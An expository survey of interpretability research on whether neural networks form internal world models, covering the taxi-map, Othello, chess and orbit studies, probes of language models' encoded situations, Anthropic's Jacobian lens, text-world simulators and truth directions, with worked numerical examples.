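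A map needs streets as well as positions, so Beckmann and colleagues also looked for the streets. They added an intersection's vector, gave the network a turn such as "north", and recorded which other intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent. A separate probe, tested on intersections it had not been fitted to, found the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time. They describe the map as highly faithful. That is fair for the positions, but the first test ranked the wrong intersection first for almost a quarter of streets.

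### A goal compass

The network also represents the direction of the taxi's destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations whose angle corresponds to that direction, with a typical error of 18 degrees, and named it the goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went roughly that way for the next 12 turns. When they removed it, more than 99 percent of the turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94 to 23 percent. Legal turns and progress toward the goal therefore depend on different parts of the network.

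The network's routes wandered because it was trained on random walks. On average, they were 3.7 times as long as the shortest routes. But the network could produce much more direct routes when its activations were pushed along a single direction, which cut the average to 1.3 times the shortest length with only a small drop in the share of rides that ended at the destination.

The compass experiments do not require planning in the stronger sense of comparing possible routes before setting off. A walker who has a compass and knows the legal turns at each corner can get across most of Manhattan by repeatedly taking the turn that points closest to the goal.

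### Why a good map led to bad routes

If the map is good, the illegal turns may come from interference between overlapping features. The network has about 4,500 intersection vectors, and most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. This arrangement, known as superposition, lets a network store more features than it has dimensions.

For example, suppose the true intersection has the vector (1, 0), another intersection has (0.65, 0.76), and the activation contains some noise, (0, 5). If the network writes the taxi's position with strength 20, the activation is (20, 5). The true intersection then scores 20 and the other scores 0.65 × 20 + 0.76 × 5 = 16.8, so the network picks the true one. If the strength drops to 10, the scores are 10 and 10.3, and the network continues as if the taxi were at the other intersection.

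Most such slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover. Slips cause failures when the signal is very weak. On training rides, the start was typically 9 turns from the destination, but in the test that produced the strange map it was 32. Situations where a ride had gone on for 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from the destination made up 0.1 percent of those on ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of those in the test, yet they produced more than half of the failures.

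Beckmann and colleagues found that confusion between overlapping intersections accounted for only about half of the illegal turns. In another 29 percent, the position signal had decayed so far that the leading intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. When they added the correct intersection's vector after every turn, the share of valid rides in the main test rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the share of successful rides with detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. This confirms the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

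They also found a flaw in the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, they could correctly identify that intersection from the activations for both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away but kept the same routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So for this network, a low score mostly means that the rest of the ride is hard, not that the network mistakes one intersection for two.

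### What survives of the 2024 conclusions

The reanalysis overturns the inference that strange routes reflect a strange internal map, but only for one of the three networks, the one trained on random walks. The table combines behavioral results from Vafa and colleagues with internal ones from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid rides with 75% random detours | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where moving the taxi usually works |
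|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 13% | 15% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 74% | 99.6% | 94% |

The networks trained on sensible routes find the shortest way almost every time but have a poor map, so Vafa and colleagues' main warning still holds that excellent predictions don't guarantee a coherent model of the domain. They are also right that none of these networks should be relied on to route a taxi when a street is closed. The network trained on random walks stores a largely coherent map, but its method of tracking position on that map fails on long rides. Whether its model counts as coherent therefore depends on whether position tracking is included.

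### Learning new tasks from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, their study of 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested for world models through learning. A person who understands a domain can pick up a new task in it from a few examples, and the guesses she makes show what she thinks matters. Their inductive bias probe applies this idea to networks. (It is a test of behavior, unlike the probes that read activations.) For Othello it works like this:

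1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network a little further on a small set of games with these labels.
3. Record its guesses for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the guesses across pairs of games.

A network that has learned the board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, because the correct label depends only on the board. It should often predict different labels for two games that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage on either test.

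The networks seemed to group boards by which moves are legal next. Their guesses were more similar for two different boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different ones. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong in places but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent with the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, because a network can use it to choose the next move without drawing on it when learning something new. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, which also had a separate vector for each intersection, so grouping by legal moves doesn't show that the finer detail is missing.

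### The planets without gravity

The best-known result of the 2025 study concerns orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

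*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not include distance. When a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities did the same task, the program found Newton's law each time.

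So the transformer hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could apply to forces. It could still have had some other model of the orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately by treating their paths as ellipses, decades before Newton explained the ellipses by a force. Training that rewards only accurate predictions of position likewise doesn't require a network to learn about forces.

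### Changing the network or its training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the force was missing because of design choices in the original network. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, tokens for neighboring positions are no more related than any other two. Even after training, its embeddings represented space imprecisely. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up.

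The decisive change was how much of the past the network received. When it got the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it got only the last two, the results were reversed, with 0.999 for the force. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough for Newton's method. If Δ is the time between observations and *a* is the planet's acceleration, then approximately

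*r*(*t* + Δ) = 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ) + Δ²*a*(*t*)

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. To predict the next position, the network has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The network with the long history made better long-range predictions, so the Keplerian approach was the right one for the task it was trained on. The experiment was also easier than the original because all the orbits had the same sun, so the network didn't have to infer any masses. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't change the activations or repeat the inductive bias test. They made it plausible that the first network failed that test because of ordinary design choices, but they haven't shown that their own network would pass it.

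A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarize the past in one state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second training task alongside next-token prediction. A small helper network must predict the transformer's next activation from its current activation and the next token. They proved that if the model masters both tasks, each activation contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future.

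On the Manhattan rides, compression rose from 0.65 with ordinary training to 0.71 with the new method, and the share of valid rides with detours rose from 85 to 95 percent. Ordinary training also did better than in 2024, partly because Teoh and colleagues trained for longer. Another method, which predicts several tokens ahead, did equally well with detours but not on compression. Beckmann and colleagues examined a network trained in the new way and found that its representation of the streets had improved most. Their probe identified the correct next intersection 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for an ordinarily trained network of the same size. The extra task rewards the network for getting from one state to the next, and on a map the streets are the links between states.

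### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Average scores can hide rare errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore built opponents that search for them. They trained 24 transformers, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move after such a sequence shows that the network is not sound.

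In the most effective attack, the opponent plays white and chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but the attack forced an illegal move from a network trained on 10 million random games in 97 percent of attempts.

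A network trained on 16 million games between human players made illegal moves in far fewer attempts, just under 40 percent, but the figure rose to 86 percent when the game began with 60 random legal moves. Good players reach only a small share of possible positions, and the network had apparently learned to keep to those positions. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in training, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

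Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear probes for the chessboard and concluded that, in most of the networks, the board the probes read plays no causal role in choosing moves. In one attack, the opponent chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but this was not an effective way to cause illegal moves. When networks trained on the larger datasets did make an illegal move under this attack, the move was nearly always illegal on the probe's board too, so the probe's board was usually accurate enough to show that the move was illegal.

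The apparent conflict with Othello-GPT may come from a difference between the experiments. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has little left to do except score the tokens, so any use it makes of the board would come earlier. Li and colleagues edited the network's activations from a middle layer through to the last. The chess result shows that a correct board in the last layer doesn't prevent illegal moves, but it is weaker evidence that the network never used a board to choose those moves.

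### What a wrong turn and a readable map can show

An illegal turn can have several causes. The network may lack a map, it may have one but lose track of its position, or it may track its position correctly but fail to apply the rules. Routes alone don't distinguish these causes, so a map reconstructed from them can be much worse than the network's internal map. Whatever the cause, a failure shows a limit on the network's reliability, which is what matters to someone who wants directions. Adversarial tests are the best way to find that limit, because a network can be almost perfect on familiar sequences and still fail easily on unfamiliar ones.

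Reading a map from the activations has the opposite weakness, since the network may not use the map. The edits to Othello boards and taxi positions show that the networks do use their maps, because the researchers predicted specific moves and the networks made them. But an edit shows this only for the kind of situation where researchers tried it, so it can't show that a network will keep using its map on a long ride.

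Looking inside a network is therefore most informative when it makes a mistake, as in the experiments on grammatical number. Beckmann and colleagues did this for the taxi rides and traced most of the illegal turns to a faulty record of the taxi's position. The chess networks' illegal moves look more like a failure to use a correct internal board, though editing the board in their middle layers would be a better test than reading it from the last layer.

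## Whether general language models use the situations they encode

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks learned from records in which everything followed fixed rules. Ordinary text isn't like this, so finding a representation of the board in a small network doesn't show that a general language model represents the situations people describe to it.

Suppose a story begins, "Alice hid the key in the drawer and told Bob it was in the safe." No rule limits what can come next, since Alice may move the key or turn out to be dreaming. The story may also never mention what else is in the drawer, whereas the state of an Othello board is complete because every square is black, white or empty. And the characters disagree about where the key is, so a model has to rely on Bob's false belief, not on the key's location, to predict his next remark well. The millions of people who wrote the text in a training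 set contradict one another in the same way.

Most experiments use short invented situations in which the researchers decide what is true, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article and check a model's activations against it.

### Reading off who lives where

Early results conflicted. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that read the final contents of several beakers from the activations of the language models BART and T5. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions and concluded that the models either weren't capturing the situation or weren't using it.

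Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recovered whole statements such as "Alice lives in Laos". They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and passages that gave the country, job and favorite food of two people. An ordinary probe can detect that a passage mentions Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but not who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) had found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models mark this with something like a tag. The activation over "Alice" is roughly a vector for the name plus a tag vector, and the activation over "Laos" contains a matching tag. The method has three steps:

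1. **Detect the words.** For every name, country, job and food, average the activations that go with it and subtract the average for its category. An activation counts as "Laos" if it scores higher on the direction for Laos than on any other country's, and as no country if every score is below a threshold.
2. **Find the tags.** Take a passage about two people and cancel the difference between their tags, so that the model can only guess between Laos and Peru. Then calculate which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, bring the right answer back. Fifty of the activation's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags.
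3. **Match them.** Assign each country, job and food to the name with the most similar tag. If the tags were (3, 1) for "Laos", (2, 0) for "Alice" and (0, 2) for "Bob", the dot products would be 6 and 2, so Laos would go to Alice.

The model uses the tags. When Feng and colleagues exchanged those 50 dimensions between two names, the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries. Exchanging random dimensions either did not have this effect or also exchanged the names.

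The probes were fitted on simple template sentences and tested on short stories and their Spanish translations. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the number of correct statements recovered divided by the number of distinct statements in the recovered and true sets combined. For example, if there are six true statements and a method recovers five of them plus one false one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

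| | Templates | Stories | Spanish | Templates, told to answer the opposite | Spanish, after training to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Probes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

In the last two columns, the model encodes the passage much more accurately than it answers questions about it. The fourth column is less surprising, because a model told to give the opposite answer needs the right answer to start from. For the fifth, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. The probes still recovered most of the statements, although they got all six right in only 9 percent of passages.

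The probes recover the content of the passage. Alice doesn't exist, so these results aren't evidence about whether the model represents real people or tracks facts about them. The encoded situation can also fail to match the passage. When a text gave the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased.

The method has only been shown to work in a small world where each property has a few dozen possible values and nothing changes. With three people, the tag similarities didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. A world that changes may be harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about seven boxes whose contents change, and reports that probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the last token found no consistent record of all the boxes.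 The model might still answer a question about one box by going back to the phrases that mention it.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

In those passages, the model could draw on what it had learned about countries and jobs. A harder test uses a structure that exists only in the prompt. Researchers arrange 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid. Without showing the model the grid, they prompt it with a random walk, a sequence in which each word is a grid neighbor of the one before. After enough steps, the model's activations for neighboring words move closer together, and the activations as a whole come to mirror the grid.

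One measure of the match is the normalized Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ_neighbors |*a_i* − *a_j*|² / Σ_all pairs |*a_i* − *a_j*|²

Suppose "apple", "river" and "chair" lie in that order on a line and each activation is a single number. Activations of 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. If "apple" and "river" swap activations, the energy rises to (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.83, so a lower energy means the activations match the order on the line better.

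In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the grid. They studied four open-weight models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13b. When the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid neighbor. When the same walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in a new reply, they struggled, although their activations matched the grid just as well.

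In the second task, the prompt followed the walk with up to ten pairs of words, such as "city" and "wing", in which the second word was always two steps below the first, and the model had to complete a new pair. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40 percent, not much better than a model could do by avoiding words from the earlier pairs. Only eight such pairs exist on that grid and the prompt showed six of them, so a model that avoided their words would have three candidates left and be right a third of the time. Some models passed 75 percent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the encoded grid is largely "inert", meaning present in the activations but unavailable for the task.

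They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, Gemini's accuracy was at or near 100%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

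Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found a way to get models to use the grid (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, September 2026). They put between 1 and 32 solved puzzles before the one the model had to solve. Each had its own walk and its own arrangement of fruit names, so the model couldn't copy the answer. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on five kinds of graph, with 300 puzzles for each, and accuracy rose in every combination before leveling off. Models from other families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 4, also improved.

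Probes identified which words were neighbors in the grid about equally well whether or not the prompt included worked examples. But the examples changed where the activations encoded this information, and probes fitted with examples in the prompt failed on activations computed without them. Erasing the directions that encoded the grid lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples.

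The two studies agree that models fail to use the situations they encode when given no worked examples, and the second shows that adding examples can reduce this failure. Matsutani and colleagues call the use "still partial" and acknowledge that some of the gain comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. They also haven't shown that moving the grid information makes it usable, since the extra examples could cause both the move and the improvement.

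### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Probes look for a property that researchers chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, instead looks for representations by their effects on the output. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction in activation space that makes a model more likely to produce a given token, either now or later in the text.

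For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the activation would change the last layer's activation, at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix *J*. Multiplying an activation *a* by *J* approximates what the remaining layers would do to it in a typical text. The model's output vectors *u_k* then score each token as usual, apart from a rescaling step:

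score of token *k* = *u_k* · (*J* *a*)

The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model is ready to express in many contexts, rather than patterns that affect a word in one particular prompt. The highest-scoring tokens often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

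The researchers then swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components. If the direction for "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" were (0, 1, 0), an activation of (4, 1, 7) would become (1, 4, 7), leaving everything unrelated to the two words unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

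The "spider" direction might have worked only because it contained a trace of "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

A model can also use the same direction to answer many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

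One experiment used Spanish passages that never named the language. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. After researchers swapped the encoded "Spanish" for "French", the model called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. So whether a model uses an encoded fact can depend on the task, and a single intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model never uses the fact.

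In the same study, most of what ordinary probes found hardly mattered for the model's answer, which shows how a good probe can mislead. The researchers fitted these probes for unstated middle steps and split each probe's direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers kept the remainder from acting through the first part.

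The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts it finds with the thoughts that people are aware of and can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also find several close similarities between Claude and the brain's "global workspace", which on their theory makes information available for report and reasoning. The Anthropic paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

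### Use without reference

The swaps are strong evidence that a general language model uses internal states that stand for something other than the next word. In one test, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they swapped "big" for "long" there, the model answered with the Chinese word for "long", so the internal state isn't tied to outputting the English word.

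But these experiments don't show that the "ant" direction refers to ants. According to the facts, the texts and people's beliefs, ants have six legs, so the new answer fits all three, as "Paris" did for the capital of France. A swap should also work for two wizards from different novels, although neither wizard exists. The experiments show that a state plays the role of a concept in the model's reasoning, but a theory of content is still needed to determine what the state is about.

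### Language models as simulators

Another way to test whether a model uses the situations it encodes is to have it predict the result of an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with five text-only environments. In a household game, for example, a player might type "open drawer 2", and the model has to produce the game's reply, a list of what is inside.

The table gives the percentage of replies that exactly matched the real reply. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on recorded sessions, using 40,000 for each of the first three environments.

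| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65 | 77 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57 | 73 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 18 | 49 | 71 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59 | 57 | 79 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0 | 0 | 49 | – |

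The replay ratio tests longer sessions. A second language model carries out a task inside the trained model's simulation, and the researchers then repeat its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the second model's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. A simulator that produced plausible replies without keeping track of the situation would score badly, because its errors would build up. The ratios above 0.9 are therefore better evidence of a consistent internal state than the accuracy figures, though they only test the parts of the state that a task involves.

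The near-perfect scores come from a specially trained model, so they are closer to the taxi results than to evidence of what general models do unprompted. Exact matching also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. GPT-5's score in TextWorld rose from 9 to 44 percent after it was given three examples, which suggests that some of its earlier errors were about phrasing rather than the game.

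Even a perfect reader couldn't predict everything from a text, because it leaves out facts such as the contents of a closed drawer. Li and colleagues gave the model a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld, which helps to explain the high scores there. WebShop has no such description, and its search results are too varied to predict well.

### Three grades of understanding

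In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding by what goes on inside a model. Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as its names and descriptions. State-of-the-world understanding requires the model to link features in ways that reflect contingent facts, and to keep track when those facts change. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts, so the model no longer has to memorize them one by one.

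Anthropic's swap experiments are good evidence of conceptual understanding. The same "spider" state arises from a description that never uses the word, and the same "France" state contributes to answers to quite different questions.

The evidence for state-of-the-world understanding is good for fixed situations and weaker for changing ones. The model relies on the tags that connect Alice with Laos, which link two features through a fact that could have been otherwise. The probes of Llama found no full record of the changing boxes, though the trained simulators evidently follow changes well enough for most of their sessions to work in the real environment. The word grids offer partial support when the model gets worked examples but barely any when it doesn't, because a model that encodes a layout and can't use it doesn't understand where anything is.

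Principled understanding has the least support here. The best candidate comes from a calculation that the Anthropic researchers gave to Opus 4.5, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and further interventions confirmed that order. A model can't have memorized every calculation of this kind, so it must have some general method. But the lens shows only the intermediate results, not how the model gets from one to the next.

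Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that models run different kinds of mechanism in parallel, so a model may have a general method for a task and still use a shortcut to answer a particular question.

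## Directions that separate true from false statements

A model that tracks where Alice lives is following a story, and no fact about the world could make that story false. But "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is a claim about a real place, and it is false. Researchers have looked for signs in a model's activations that it represents such statements as false. Most have looked for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

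### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest method needs only a list of statements with known answers. A researcher runs each statement through the model, records one activation for it, and subtracts the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

*t* = mean(true) − mean(false)

Suppose activations had three entries. Two true statements give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with a mean of (4, 1, 1), and two false ones give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), with a mean of (1, 2, 1). The truth direction *t* is the true mean minus the false mean, (3, −1, 0). To classify a new statement, the researcher subtracts the mean of all four activations, (2.5, 1.5, 1), from its activation and takes the dot product of the result with *t*. An activation of (4, 2, 1) becomes (1.5, 0.5, 0) and scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The score is positive, so the statement is classified as true. Subtracting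 the false mean from the true mean removes whatever the two sets of statements have in common, such as being short English sentences about cities, but any other average difference between them also affects *t*.

The researcher also has to choose where in the sentence to record the activation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared positions in Llama-2 models. The prompt contained two statements labeled "TRUE" and "FALSE", then an unlabeled one that put Chicago in Canada. Marks and Tegmark replaced activations, one layer and position at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the model's answer shifted toward "TRUE". The replacement mattered in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the period), and just before the model's answer. The activations at the city's name probably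 encode which city it is, and those just before the answer probably encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations at the end of the statement encode whether the whole statement is true, and several later studies have also examined activations there.

Most of these studies report a score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 4, 2 and 1 and two false ones score 3 and 0, the true statement scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect direction gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so reversing the direction would make it perfect. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff between "true" and "false", which is convenient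 but can slightly overstate how well a direction classifies statements. A direction can have an AUROC of 1 on both cities and chemistry and still misclassify many statements under a single cutoff if the two topics need different ones.

Picking the best of many layers can raise the chance level above 0.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single axis, computed without training a probe, scored 0.938 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With shuffled labels, picking the best layer still gave an average score of 0.588. A full linear probe scored 0.989, so the single axis missed some of the available information.

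### True text and likely text

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. It was fairly accurate on statements about topics such as animals, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements.

Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labeling any statements as true or false. Their method takes pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and looks for a direction along which the two are far apart, with one probably true and the other probably false. Because it needs no labels, the method could in principle be used on questions that nobody can answer yet. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that many properties other than truth separate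 such pairs in the same way, such as being a sentence that most Westerners believe.

Marks and Tegmark had a different concern, that a supposed truth direction might only measure how likely a sentence is to appear in text. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also much more likely to appear than "The city of Paris is in Japan", and a network trained to predict text would be expected to represent that likelihood.

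They tested this in two ways. First, they used sentences for which truth and likelihood conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is still "France", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between being true and being likely was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish. Second, they built a control set of text that stated no facts and ended in either the model's most likely token or its hundredth most likely. A probe fitted to this set detects likely text. It did well on ordinary translations, where likelihood and truth almost coincide (a correlation of 0.95), but did worse than chance on some of the sets where they conflict.

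Truth probes did much better on topics they were not fitted to. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes fitted only to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations as true or false. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is good evidence that the activations carry something more general than facts about one topic.

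Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the model by adding the truth direction to its activations at the end of a false statement. They again used a prompt with labeled examples, this time about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. A direction computed from averages over statements about cities, half of them negated, scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Subtracting that direction from the activations for true statements scored 0.97.

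A direction fitted by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as well. Marks and Tegmark argue that this happens because logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates two groups. If another feature overlaps with truth, the fitted direction tilts away from that feature to avoid interference. The tilted direction classifies well, but it is no longer the direction along which the model stores truth.

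However, the direction for likely text, computed from averages, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, perhaps because likelihood and truth almost coincide for these translations. The interventions therefore separate the two less cleanly than the classification results do. None of the tests could separate truth from common belief, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements.

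### What "not" does to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann describe adding negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the classifiers had some training on other negated sentences.

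A classifier that only detected whether two words are closely associated would give "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" the same label, since both contain "Beijing" and "China". If every sentence in the training set is affirmative, the true sentences are also the ones whose words are closely associated, so the classifier can learn to detect either truth or association.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a more exact explanation. They give each statement two labels. The first, τ, is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, *p*, is its polarity, +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then approximate the activation as

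*a* = *μ* + τ *t_G* + τ*p* *t_P*

where *μ* is the average for the topic. The general direction *t_G* points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction *t_P* points from false to true for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones.

The product τ*p* is +1 if the claim would be true without any "not", and −1 if it would be false. "Paris is not in Japan" negates the false claim "Paris is in Japan". The sentence is true (τ = 1) and negated (*p* = −1), so τ*p* is −1. An activation can therefore record both whether the sentence is true and whether the claim inside it is true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used a reworked version of Burns and colleagues' method to find a direction for each in Llama-2, plus a third for whether the sentence contains a negation.

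Whether a direction fitted to affirmative sentences also separates true from false negated sentences depends on which is stronger, τ or τ*p*. Suppose activations have two entries, one for τ and one for τ*p*, with weights of 0.3 and 1 in an early layer and 1 and 0.3 in a later layer. The affirmative sentences then give a truth direction of (0.3, 1) − (−0.3, −1) = (0.6, 2) in the early layer and (2, 0.6) in the later layer.

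| Statement | True? | Early activation | Score | Later activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (0.3, 1) | 2.18 | (1, 0.3) | 2.18 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−0.3, −1) | −2.18 | (−1, −0.3) | −2.18 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (0.3, −1) | −1.82 | (1, −0.3) | 1.82 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−0.3, 1) | 1.82 | (−1, 0.3) | −1.82 |

The direction misclassifies both negated statements in the early layer and classifies all four statements correctly in the later layer. The two layers look equally good if tested only on affirmative statements. In general, if the weights are *g* and *q*, a true negated statement scores 2(*g*² − *q*²). When the weights are equal, this score is zero and the direction classifies negated statements no better than chance, which is roughly what Levinstein and Herrmann found.

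Including negated statements when computing the direction fixes this. In the early layer, the two true statements then average (0.3, 0) and the two false ones average (−0.3, 0). The second entry cancels out in each average, so the direction is their difference, (0.6, 0), which classifies all four statements correctly. But the scores are only 0.18 and −0.18, so a little noise would cause misclassifications.

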